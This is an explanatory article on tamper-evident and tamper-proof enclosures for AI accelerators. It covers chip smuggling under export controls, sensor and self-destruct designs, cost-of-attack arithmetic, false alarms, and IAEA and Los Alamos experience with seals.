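# Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware for AI chips: seals, video surveillance and enforcement

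## What do "tamper-evident" and "tamper-proof" mean for an AI chip?

Tamper-evident hardware for AI chips keeps a mark when someone physically opens, moves or alters it. Tamper-proof hardware, as policy writers use the term, prevents an intruder from gaining anything by tampering, if necessary by making the chip useless. These techniques are older than their application to AI chips. Nuclear inspectors put seals on material they cannot watch all year, and manufacturers have enclosed cryptographic processors in protective casings for decades.

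Interest in making AI chips tamper-evident or tamper-proof followed from export controls. In October 2022 the United States Department of Commerce restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it tightened the rules, partly because it worried that chips sold to other countries were ending up in China. A second use is still hypothetical. If governments one day agree to limit AI development, each will want a way to check how the others use their chips.

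### How a seller loses sight of a chip

A data-centre AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the bulk arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Nvidia designs most of those in use, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one system built from them, Nvidia's NVL72. Two AI chips share a board with an ordinary processor and two network cards. Two boards make a tray, which slides into a rack, and eighteen trays hold the system's 72 chips. A network connects the racks, because large models need thousands of chips at once. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, for example.

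An intruder may "open" the hardware by pulling out a tray, unscrewing a board or cutting into the chip itself. A secure enclosure, which is a casing that detects or resists entry, can go around the chip, the board, the tray or the whole rack.

Neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to tell who held a chip after export, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Smuggling typically starts with a lawful shipment to an approved buyer, and the goods are then resold until they reach a forbidden one. Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, but anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one case that CNAS cites, a smuggler set up a shell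 company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. By count alone, that is more than the 2,048 chips on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model.

Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its export terms forbid. It is easy to confuse with tampering and misuse. Tampering means altering the chip or the hardware around it. Misuse means that approved users run forbidden work, such as a training run above an agreed limit, on an unaltered chip in its approved location.

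The distinction matters in practice because nothing in the Malaysian scheme required anyone to open a chip. A seal on each chip's casing would have arrived in China intact. Protection against tampering helps prevent diversion only if it ties the chip to a place, so that moving the chip breaks something, or if it guards a function inside the chip that a smuggler would have to defeat. This might be a location check or an operating licence (a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or slows down). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about misuse: methods for verifying what a chip computes depend on nobody having tampered with the chip. Anti-tamper hardware protects the tools that might detect a forbidden training run, but does not detect one itself.

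### One tray, four designs

Suppose a data centre abroad has a tray of four AI chips. The operator, which holds and runs the chips, has promised to leave the tray closed. The verifier, which checks the operator's claims, may be a regulator, the manufacturer or a treaty body, and it sends an inspector every June and December. In March, the operator's engineers open the tray to reach the component that enforces a location limit.

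If the tray is *tamper-evident*, the interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find, but nothing stops the interference. The engineers finish their work in March. The verifier learns of it in June, if the inspector checks this tray and the engineers have not restored or replaced the seal. Until then the operator has four working chips without a location limit, and it still has them the day after the inspection. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend tamper-evident enclosures where inspectors can reach the chips and nobody needs to prevent misuse immediately. They also expect quicker development of these enclosures, which probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism.

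*Tamper-resistant* hardware makes the same job require time, skill and equipment. Perhaps the engineers need three weeks and a laboratory instead of one night, and ruin a chip in the process. But resistance alone doesn't reveal tampering. If the engineers succeed and remove the traces, the verifier may not find out in June, or ever, and the operator has three chips that work without restriction.

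A *tamper-responsive* tray has sensors that detect the entry and trigger a reaction while the engineers are still at work. Reuel and colleagues describe reactions ranging from deleting the secrets stored on a chip (zeroization) to permanent self-destruction. Deletion may leave the operator with four chips that still compute but can no longer prove their identity, while self-destruction leaves only scrap. A destroyed chip cannot send the verifier a report of the break-in. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone should investigate when the signal fails to arrive. After the March break-in, the verifier would notice the missing signal within a day or so, but a power cut or a failed cable would also stop the signal.

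*Tamper-proof* is the loosest of the four terms. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), which much of the later literature builds on, describes tamper-proof enclosures as ones that nobody can get past to modify the chip without compromising its operation. In practice, that means combining strong tamper resistance with a tamper response. The verifier could then send fewer inspectors, since the engineers would either fail to get in or end up with a tray that no longer works. If the enclosure fails, however, the outcome is worse than with a seal, because the operator has four unrestricted chips and the verifier, trusting the enclosure, has cancelled the June visit.

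*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a slightly different kind of chip, which blocks its own essential operations whenever it lacks a current authorisation, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Such a chip still needs protection against tampering, because an intruder would first target the circuits that check for the authorisation.

### Why "proof" is a matter of cost

No published design has been shown to be literally tamper-proof. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but researchers have broken an older model from one of the same makers. Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state could probably get into today's best enclosures. Reuel and colleagues say there is limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

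That need not make the hardware worthless. The test that Petrie and Aarne propose is whether circumvention costs more than it brings in, for most actors in most circumstances. A little arithmetic shows what the test depends on. Suppose that finding a way past the protection costs F, that applying it costs c for each chip (counting the chips ruined in the attempt), and that each freed chip is worth b to the attacker. Freeing n chips pays only if

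F + nc < nb.

Suppose, using invented figures, that F is $50 million and b is $20,000. If the attack costs nothing per chip, as with a software flaw that works on every chip at once, it pays above 2,500 chips. If it costs $15,000 per chip, it pays only above 10,000 chips. If it costs $25,000 per chip, it never pays, even if it works. The cost per chip therefore matters more than whether a laboratory can break one specimen. Petrie and Aarne say that this marginal cost is difficult to estimate.

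Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reaches a similar view by sorting attackers into three tiers. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks. Well-funded non-state groups can mount selective physical attacks. States with specialised semiconductor laboratories can take a chip apart, but doing this to thousands of chips is economically implausible even for them. Ansari worries more about a state planting a weakness during design or manufacture, because the weakness then spreads through the whole production run. In the terms above, such an attack has a large F and a c close to zero.

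The arithmetic also applies only if the attacker wants computing power. An attacker who wants a secret, such as a signing key or the weights of a valuable model, may need to open only one device, in which case a high cost per chip protects very little.

### Covert and overt adversaries

Whether the attacker minds being caught matters as much as cost. CNAS uses "adversary" in the security engineering sense of anyone who tries to get around a protection, so a firm evading a regulation is an adversary whatever its government's relations with Washington. A covert adversary is an operator who will tamper only if it expects to stay undetected, while an overt adversary will tamper even if everyone learns of it.

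The January 2024 CNAS report distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings for this kind of hardware. The first seems to cover operators who have little to gain from tampering, and the security features already in commercial chips may be enough there. According to CNAS, those features do not usually withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

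Petrie and Aarne describe the other two settings in more detail. They treat an AI company under domestic regulation as a covert adversary. Because it has to fear whistleblowers, they expect it to confide in only a few trusted employees. They also expect any physical tampering either to leave traces that are hard to find or to involve only a few devices, which the company can plausibly report as lost. The circle of employees may be larger than they expect, since in their own example dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests. A state inside a treaty is also a covert adversary, since a state that broke the treaty openly would leave nothing to verify, but it can put hundreds of specialists on the task. A state that decides to break its commitments openly might assign thousands, and can set up a routine for disabling the protection on all its chips.

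A reliable tamper-evident seal deters a covert operator, which wants to use the chips in forbidden ways without losing further shipments, its licence or its standing in the treaty. An overt operator has already accepted those losses, so the seal does not deter it, and the verifier learns only when the seal was broken. Against an overt operator, the hardware itself has to resist tampering for long enough to matter or destroy what the operator hoped to use.

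An attacker's willingness to be detected is separate from its skill, and the literature sometimes conflates the two. Ansari argues that even for states, the right standard is the kind of tamper evidence the International Atomic Energy Agency relies on, because no chip will keep a state laboratory out. That seems right for a capable state that wants to stay in the agreement. However, tamper evidence does not help with a state that has left the agreement, even if its laboratories are modest.

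Smuggling can involve both covert and overt behavior. A reseller in a third country acts covertly because it wants more chips next quarter and has to fool inspectors. The final buyer, in a country that admits no inspectors, can act like an overt adversary and break every seal, because nobody will come to check. A seal can therefore help to catch only the reseller, and only while the chips are still within reach.

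The rollout CNAS proposed in 2024 follows the same logic. It would begin with early operating licences, introduced through firmware updates. Tamper-evident chips would come next and would be adequate where occasional inspections are possible. Later generations would move towards tamper-proofing to reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate security into the hardware.

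### From a trace to a consequence

A mark left by tampering on a tray does not by itself restrain anyone, even a covert operator. It can deter tampering only if someone sees it, traces it to a party that can be held responsible, and penalizes that party.

Tamper evidence works only if tampering leaves a trace and someone looks for it. In the Malaysian case there was probably no trace, since the chips travelled unaltered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety research organisation, has a design for checking how AI hardware is used. Its paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes guarding, access control and inspection prerequisites, and does not rely on seals alone. An operator could hide a broken seal from an inspector simply by reporting the tray as lost.

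Attributing a broken seal to an attacker is difficult because honest operators also open trays. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and the company attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Some of these faults require a technician to open a tray, and a broken seal looks much the same after a repair as after an attack. Without a record of who opened each tray and why, an inspector can do little more than suspect tampering. Even if the inspector can prove it, those responsible may be hard to find if the chips were bought through a shell company.

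The last step is to impose a consequence. Suppose the inspector finds the seal broken, rules out a repair as the cause and identifies the operator as responsible. The four chips are still running. If the verifier cannot fine the operator, withhold future shipments or switch anything off, the operator keeps the chips and learns that it can open the next tray too.

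## How would a chip resist tampering or disable itself?

If a tray disables its own chips when someone opens it, the operator can no longer use them, and the verifier does not have to devise a penalty afterwards. Some cryptographic hardware already uses a milder version of this. When someone drills into a module that stores a bank's keys, the module erases them.

To resist tampering, an AI chip would need sensors that detect entry, a power source that keeps them running, a circuit that determines whether a reading means an attack, and a mechanism that makes the chip unusable or at least erases its secrets. Engineers have built all of these for other devices, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has tested them extensively on the high-performance chips used to train AI. Most of the research concerns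 smart cards and microcontrollers, which use very little power.

### Sensing an intruder

In the example of the four-chip tray, the manufacturer could line the casing with a thin conductor that winds back and forth across every wall. A circuit inside would continuously measure the conductor's electrical resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). If the operator's engineers cut through the wall in March, they would break or disturb the conductor and change the measurement.

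An anti-tamper radio monitors the space inside the casing rather than its walls. A transmitter broadcasts radio waves, and a receiver records how they reflect off the interior. Opening the lid or inserting a tool changes the reflections. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype they cite had been tested only with metallic probes, which leaves its sensitivity to other materials uncertain. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) combines the radio with a panel whose reflections a controller can change electronically.

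Some attacks disturb a chip without breaching the casing. Petrie and Aarne therefore add sensors for radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage, temperature and rate of temperature change. They also suggest spreading the sensors out and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an intruder cannot defeat the whole system at a single point.

The designer then has to set the threshold at which the circuit treats a change as an attack. Suppose the conductor normally measures 1,000 ohms and drifts by up to 10 ohms either way as the chips' temperature changes. A trigger set at 1,011 ohms would catch slight disturbances, but might also fire by mistake on a hot day. A trigger set at 1,100 ohms would hardly ever fire by mistake, but could miss the smaller changes caused by a careful intruder. Adding independent sensors makes false alarms more frequent if any one of them can set off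 the response. With ten sensors that each fire wrongly once in 10,000 years of operation, the response would be set off by mistake about once in 1,000 years. Requiring two sensors to agree would cut false alarms sharply, but an intruder who kept all but one sensor from firing would get in.

The designers also have to settle who can set off the response. In the design of Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the detection and response circuits are self-contained. They have no connection to the added processor that checks how the chip is used, so nobody can trigger them remotely. This matters to a foreign buyer, who would otherwise have to worry that the seller could wreck a data centre with one message. (An operating licence does give an outsider power over the chip, but a renewed licence restores it.)

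### Keeping the sensors powered

Tamper sensors that rely on external power offer little protection, because a chip spends weeks without it in crates and warehouses, and may spend much longer in a smuggling scheme. The obvious remedy is a battery inside or outside the enclosure. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest supplying power throughout shipment, as hauliers do for refrigerated goods.

The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* proposes a harsher alternative, in which a powered circuit holds back the self-destruct mechanism and losing power triggers it. An intruder then gains nothing by draining the battery, but an honest owner who lets it run out in storage also loses the chips. In an ordinary battery-powered design, a flat battery leaves only the enclosure's physical strength to protect the chips, and whoever has them can take as long as they like to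 open it.

### A key made from the casing

A *physically unclonable function*, or PUF, can protect a chip in storage without a battery by turning small manufacturing differences into a secret key. No two casings, for example, have exactly the same electrical properties. Each time the system starts, a circuit could measure a conductor embedded in the casing wall and compute the key from the measurements. The manufacturer uses that key to encrypt something the chip needs. The key isn't stored anywhere while the power is off. If someone drills into the casing during that time, the next measurements differ, the circuit computes the wrong key, and the encrypted material stays unreadable.

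PUFs already exist in commercial chips, but they usually derive the key from the chip's own memory cells. O'Gara and colleagues note that this kind does not protect anything else on the chip. Someone could cut open the casing and the memory cells would still produce the right key, so a PUF meant to protect against tampering has to derive its key from the casing.

Even then, a PUF is less effective against an attack on a running system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in closer to milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a design that largely avoids this problem by combining the two methods. At start-up, the sensing circuit derives the key from the casing. It then switches to active monitoring, and deletes the key and the decrypted data if it detects an intruder. The two methods work well together because active monitoring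 is needed while the machine is running, when it has external power.

Another problem is harder to fix. Losing its key disables a tampered chip only if the key is needed to decrypt something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware (the built-in software that operates the hardware). But the firmware may be the same on every chip of that model. Petrie and Aarne observe that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain it only once to revive all of the attacker's chips, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. In the previous section's cost test, obtaining the firmware is a fixed cost, and using the copy adds little cost per chip.

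The key is also exposed briefly whenever the circuit reads it, because it passes through wires and registers that an attacker might be able to observe with laboratory instruments. Petrie and Aarne suggest placing these parts where nobody can reach them without first destroying the casing that generates the key. That sounds right in principle, but the key's security would then depend on the exact geometry of the enclosure, which would need testing for each design.

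### Erasing keys or destroying the chip

How a chip should respond to tampering depends on what the intruder wants. If the intruder wants a secret, erasing it is enough. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for comprehensive tamper protection on the accelerators that hold a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy. Encryption alone cannot protect the weights there, because the chip has to decrypt them to compute with them. The standard names key erasure as one possible response and leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment.

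Erasing a chip's signing key also ends remote attestation, in which the chip signs statements about its identity and software. A verifier would want this, since it should not trust statements from a chip that someone has opened. But someone who buys smuggled chips in a country without inspectors never intended to prove anything to a verifier, and the chip works just as well for them without the key.

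The erasure hurts such a customer only if it removes something the chip needs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deleting the key that a chip requires to boot, or the calibration constants for the circuits that exchange data with other components. The calibration constants seem more promising to the extent that they differ from chip to chip, because one leaked set could not then be used to restore many chips. An attacker who learned the manufacturer's tuning procedure could still work them out again.

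A physically destroyed chip cannot be restored. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to destroy a chip, some of which could be used much sooner than others.

Overvoltage is the simplest way for a chip to disable itself. Capacitors charge during normal operation, and when sensors detect an intruder, the capacitors discharge into critical parts of the chip and burn them out. The extra circuitry can sit next to the main chip, so the manufacturer does not have to redesign it. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for retrofitting.

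An antifuse is the opposite of an ordinary fuse. It starts as a gap in a circuit, and a high voltage permanently closes it. A designer could scatter thousands or millions of antifuses through a chip that works only while they are in the right pattern. To disable the chip, the tamper response would close large numbers of them at once. Petrie and Aarne rate this as highly effective, but it cannot be added to existing chips.

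The most experimental option is a thin layer of reactive material on the chip's surface. A small electrical pulse ignites the layer, and the heat destroys the circuits underneath. Petrie and Aarne do not say whether the layer could be retrofitted to existing chips. Applying it seems easier during packaging than after the chip has been mounted on a board and covered by a cooler. O'Gara and colleagues also mention research on acids and on materials that expand and shatter the silicon.

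An attacker can also separate a retrofitted component from the accelerator more easily than a circuit built into it. A retrofitted self-destruct mechanism therefore needs an enclosure that protects the mechanism and its connections as well as the chip. False alarms are more costly when the mechanism destroys the chip by discharging a capacitor than when it erases a key, because the owner must buy a new accelerator instead of just doing administrative work.

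### Getting the heat out

Nvidia's B200, the chip generation in the NVL72 system, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, as much as a small electric heater. At that power, a tray of four chips gives off 4.8 kilowatts, and a rack of 72 gives off more than 86 kilowatts. All of that heat has to pass out through the secure enclosure.

The designer can put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler. Every layer there makes the chip hotter, by an amount equal to the heat flow times the layer's thermal resistance:

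temperature rise = P × R.

A sensing layer with a thermal resistance of 0.01 °C per watt would add a negligible 0.1 °C to the temperature of a security processor that gives off 10 watts. It would add 12 °C to a B200 giving off 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne conclude that a layer in this position has to be very thin and conduct heat very well.

Alternatively, the enclosure can contain both the chip and its cooler, but then the coolant has to get in and out. Most data centres still cool their chips with air, which needs openings that could give an attacker access. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with metallised foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path inside. An anti-tamper radio could check whether the foam has kept its shape.

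Liquid cooling, which the NVL72 requires, may be easier to combine with an enclosure. The pipes could pass through the wall with a similar porous barrier inside them. Or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no coolant crosses the boundary. Both designs are only proposals, and a builder would have to show that they still remove 86 kilowatts of heat after several years of use and that changes in coolant temperature don't set off the tamper sensors.

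### From a single chip to a whole rack

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody open an enclosure once the manufacturer has closed it, because a repair is an ideal pretext for tampering. The burden of that rule depends on how much hardware each enclosure holds.

Suppose that 2% of chips fail each year (an invented rate) and that failures are independent. After a year, the chance that an enclosure contains a failed chip is 2% for a single chip, about 8% for a tray of four, and about 77% (1 − 0.98⁷²) for a rack of 72. After four years, the operator should expect five or six dead chips in the rack. Cables, pumps and network cards fail as well. A rack that nobody may open would therefore need spare chips from the start. Petrie and Aarne think this is easier in a system like the NVL72, where chips communicate through central switches, than in a grid like the one that connects Google's TPU accelerators,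 where a single dead device complicates the routing of data.

A larger enclosure is also a more attractive target because it holds more chips. Suppose that getting through an enclosure of any size costs an attacker $100,000, and that a freed chip is worth $20,000, as in the earlier example. If each chip has its own enclosure, the attack costs five times what it brings in. With four chips in a tray, it costs $25,000 per chip, which is still more than a chip is worth. With 72 chips in a rack, it costs about $1,400 per chip, and the attack is very profitable. To make it unprofitable, the designer would have to make the rack enclosure more than ten times as hard to defeat as the tray enclosure, even though its larger surface leaves more room for flaws.

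Even so, the first enclosures may well be large, because large ones are quicker to develop. An enclosure the size of a standard tray or rack does not need to fit tightly around one particular chip, and its designers need less help from the chip's manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne note that even a whole data centre could count as the enclosure, which would then be a building with guards and cameras.

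An enclosure around the chip alone can go on early in the supply chain, and it covers an attacker's likely target with only a small protected surface. But all data leaving the chip then has to be encrypted. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting an H100's traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, would require roughly 3% of the chip's computing power if the chip did the work itself. Encrypting all traffic to its memory would require roughly 11%, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

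Nvidia has since moved in this direction for commercial reasons. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every data connection across its 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. This makes small enclosures more practical, because someone tapping the connection between two enclosures would see only encrypted data, but it does not make the chips harder to open.

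Small enclosures also leave an intruder free to rebuild everything around the chip. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. An intact seal on the chip would not have prevented this. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components, so that each checks the identity of the others and won't work if they have been changed. An operator would then need the manufacturer's help to replace a failed part, so repairs would again be a problem. A small enclosure inside a large one would be safer than either alone, but it would have the drawbacks of both.

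### A hundred false alarms a year

If 100,000 chips each sat in an enclosure with a 0.1% chance per year of destroying its chip by mistake, about 100 working chips would be lost each year. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would cost $3 million a year, on hardware worth $3 billion.

This is a minor interruption to work. At the same rate, enclosures would have added two or three interruptions to the 466 in Meta's Llama 3 training run. O'Gara and colleagues are right that even a low rate creates operational problems in a large cluster, but at 0.1% these problems would be far fewer than ordinary hardware failures.

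Putting more chips in each enclosure does not change the average loss if the false-alarm rate per enclosure stays the same. With 72 chips per rack, there would be about 1,400 enclosures and one or two false alarms a year, so the operator would still lose around 100 chips a year. But it would lose a whole rack at a time, which would disrupt a training run much more than smaller, more frequent losses.

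False alarms are a larger problem for the verifier. If they occur independently and average 100 a year, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 10. An operator could therefore destroy ten chips while practising tampering, report them as false alarms, and stay well within the normal variation. To detect this, the verifier would have to inspect the remains, but the self-destruct mechanism may have burnt away the evidence. This is a reason to store or transmit the sensor readings before the mechanism fires.

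Many false alarms may also happen at once. When the cooling fails in a data hall, thousands of enclosures heat up together. If their temperature sensors trigger the tamper response, the operator could lose them all in one afternoon. An average of 100 false alarms a year is a poor measure of that risk. A buyer would want to know how the enclosures behave in a fire, a flood or a long power cut before installing 100,000 of them.

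### How close does this come to proof?

The four levels of the FIPS 140 standard give some idea of what a good enclosure can do. For physical security, level 1 requires little more than production-grade components. Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals or coatings. Level 3 requires the device to erase its keys when someone opens a cover or door. Level 4 requires a complete protective envelope that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases the keys. The device must also stay secure when the voltage or temperature leaves its normal range.

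Level 4 therefore tests whether a small device can protect its secrets. It does not require the device to destroy itself, and it was not written for kilowatt processors. O'Gara and colleagues propose a version of levels 3 and 4 for AI hardware, with additional requirements for high-performance chips and for side channels, which leak information through things like power consumption.

The four level 4 devices that Petrie and Aarne found come from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Neither publishes much about how its protection works, probably because hardware makers often rely partly on secrecy to protect their products. The lack of any publicly known break is only weak evidence that the devices are secure, because outsiders can't study the designs and a state that had broken one would have good reason to keep that secret.

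In 2001, researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted a secret key from an older IBM device, the IBM 4758, through a weakness in the software that ran on it. They did not have to get through the casing. Even a perfect enclosure around an AI chip would likewise not protect against a flaw in the chip's firmware.

O'Gara and colleagues call hardware "tamper-proof" if no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to tamper with it. By that definition, if Petrie and Aarne are right about what states can break, no current enclosure is tamper-proof against a state, though one might still be tamper-proof against a reseller in Malaysia.

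It is unclear whether chips are becoming easier or harder to tamper with. O'Gara and colleagues note that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to examine and alter chips are getting cheaper, while chips are getting more intricate and so harder to attack. They also think the short life of AI hardware offers some protection. If a new generation appears every two years and fixes the weaknesses of the last, attackers have to keep starting again. This helps less with smuggled chips, which remain useful to a buyer who can't get the new ones.

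Petrie and Aarne point out that states under a treaty may help to develop the hardware used to police them, which would give one of them the chance to plant a weakness. Publishing the design would let others look for such a weakness, but would give up the secrecy that current makers depend on.

### Prototypes and waiting times

The 2024 flexHEG memo projected that a consolidated research effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes of chips with built-in guarantees by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as requiring research and development, a category for ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes. Work on tamper-proof enclosures is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster, cites a 2026 proposal by Happel for such enclosures around accelerators.

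In the neighbouring market for chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure, AMD introduced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips in November 2026. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AMD bonds a second piece of silicon, full of sensors, to the back of the main one. If someone tampers with or removes the second piece, the chip does not boot. According to AMD, no other reconfigurable chip has built-in protection against attacks from the back.

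AMD had reason to protect its chips from physical attacks. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips to protect from physical attacks* describes two cases from earlier in 2026 in which researchers attacked older AMD chips. In one they reconstructed complete circuit designs, and in the other they recovered part of a protected configuration file. Both times AMD replied that those chips were not designed to withstand such attacks. In the later case it advised customers at high risk to consider enclosures or protective coatings.

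The new chips show that a large manufacturer will put tamper sensors inside the package if customers pay for them, but they are far from a self-disabling accelerator. AMD is marketing them for defence systems, networking equipment and financial technology, and doesn't expect to have samples until the second half of 2027. According to TechRadar, AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. In a data-centre accelerator, heat leaves through the back of the silicon, so a sensor layer there would run into the 12-degree problem described above.

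The CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. Ansari points out that the same researchers added another four years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread, which makes the total five and a half to eight years.

Petrie and Aarne reach a similar total using a different method. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the protection to all leading chip designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new generation to displace the old one in frontier AI development. They base the second range on how quickly Nvidia's earlier generations lost their share of installed computing power. Together, the two stages take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work in earnest. If one started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones at the frontier between autumn 2030 and the end of 2034. If growth in computing power slowed, this would take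 longer because the old chips would make up a larger share of the total.

Both ranges rest on rough guesses about how long chip design takes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Neither range covers when the unprotected chips already in circulation will become harmless, and that date may matter more for export controls. An older chip that is useless to a leading AI company can still be valuable to a military laboratory that has no better one.

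Retrofitting would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a team could adapt existing tamper-evident methods to AI data centres within one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work. They recommend starting with this adaptation and treating an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state as a separate project. For chips already abroad, protection in the next few years will therefore consist mostly of seals, locks and cameras.

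## What does a seal prove, and how reliable are seals?

A seal records that someone got in but does not stop them. If someone tears the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle, for example, the next person to open the bottle can see the tear. In *Research on Improving Cargo Security* (2006), Roger Johnston of Los Alamos National Laboratory defines a lock, by contrast, as a device to delay, complicate or discourage entry.

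A lock on the tray of four AI chips might delay the operator's engineers by ten minutes in March. With a seal, they could open the tray immediately but would then have to make the seal look untouched before June.

### From application to removal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, relies on seals between inspections. Its inspectors seal containers, hatches and their own cameras. The IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology* reports that the agency verified 27,900 seals in 2021. More than 17,000 of them were passive seals, which need no power, according to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*.

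The traditional passive seal, in use since the 1960s, is a copper and brass cap about the size of a coin. Before use, staff mark the inside of each cap with random scratches and smears of solder, then photograph the marks. These give the seal a unique identity, without which an intruder could replace it with a new one. At the site, the inspector loops a wire through the container's closure, threads the ends into the seal, snaps the cap shut and records which seal is on which container.

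Months or years later, an inspector examines the wire and the container, cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters in Vienna. Staff there open the seal and compare the scratches with the photographs. If the scratches match and the wire and container were undamaged, the IAEA concludes that nobody has opened the container since the seal went on. It calls this continuity of knowledge.

An intact seal on a container's door proves little if someone has cut through the back wall and welded it shut again. The 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* therefore treats the container, the wire and the seal as one system, and inspectors have to examine all three. For some containers, the IAEA uses a laser scanner that maps the pits and dents in the surface and compares them with an earlier scan.

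Even a perfect seal cannot show what was in the container when the inspector closed it. If an operator altered an AI chip before the inspector sealed the tray, and the inspector did not check the chip, an intact seal would not reveal the alteration.

### Metal, fibre-optic and electronic seals

Metal cap seals are cheap and simple, but each can be used only once, and inspectors get the result only after the seal has been sent to Vienna. Inspectors can check fibre-optic seals on site. One of these, the IAEA's COBRA seal, uses a cable of many optical fibres instead of a metal wire. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibres at random, so light shone through the cable shows a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and again at each visit. The IAEA installs about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, usually alongside a metal cap seal so that inspectors don't have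 to rely on either one alone.

The IAEA has also developed a successor to the metal cap, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, which inspectors check with a handheld reader. The reader records who attached the seal, where and when, details that inspectors used to write down themselves. The IAEA planned to expand the new seal's use from 2023 and eventually to replace all the copper and brass seals. The change was slow, partly because a new seal has to balance cost, security and ease of use (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021, *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*).

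Electronic seals can record every opening. The IAEA's electronic optical sealing system (EOSS) sends a pulse of light around a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second. If the pulse doesn't return, the seal stores the time, the date and how long the loop stayed open. The same seal can be used again once the loop is closed, so it suits equipment that people have to open regularly. Inspectors can also read it remotely.

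The EOSS is itself tamper-responsive. A fine wire mesh lines its housing, and if someone drills through it, the seal erases the keys that prove its identity. A backup battery that lasts about ten years keeps this protection running, but the main batteries last only two years. An operator with thousands of electronic seals would therefore be replacing batteries constantly, unless it ran the seals on external power.

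### The Los Alamos tests

Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos spent more than a decade trying to defeat seals. The team defined defeating a seal as getting past it without leaving anything that the usual inspection would detect. Cutting a seal off does not count, because the inspector would notice, so by this definition North Korea did not defeat the IAEA seals it openly removed.

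In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (1996), Johnston and Garcia reported defeating all 94 seals they studied, all but three of which were passive. The 132 attacks they demonstrated took 4.3 minutes on average, ranging from three seconds to just over two hours, and needed equipment costing $56 on average.

Ten years later the number had risen to 244 seals, and the team had defeated every one. The figures below, from Johnston's *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), describe the fastest attack on each seal.

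| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a practised attacker | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking one more seal of the same kind | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Expensive seals did hardly better than cheap ones. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time an attacker needed to defeat the seal. Johnston, Warner and colleagues also report in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (2005) that electronic seals were often easier to defeat than inexpensive mechanical ones. At least 20 of the seals they defeated were in use for nuclear purposes.

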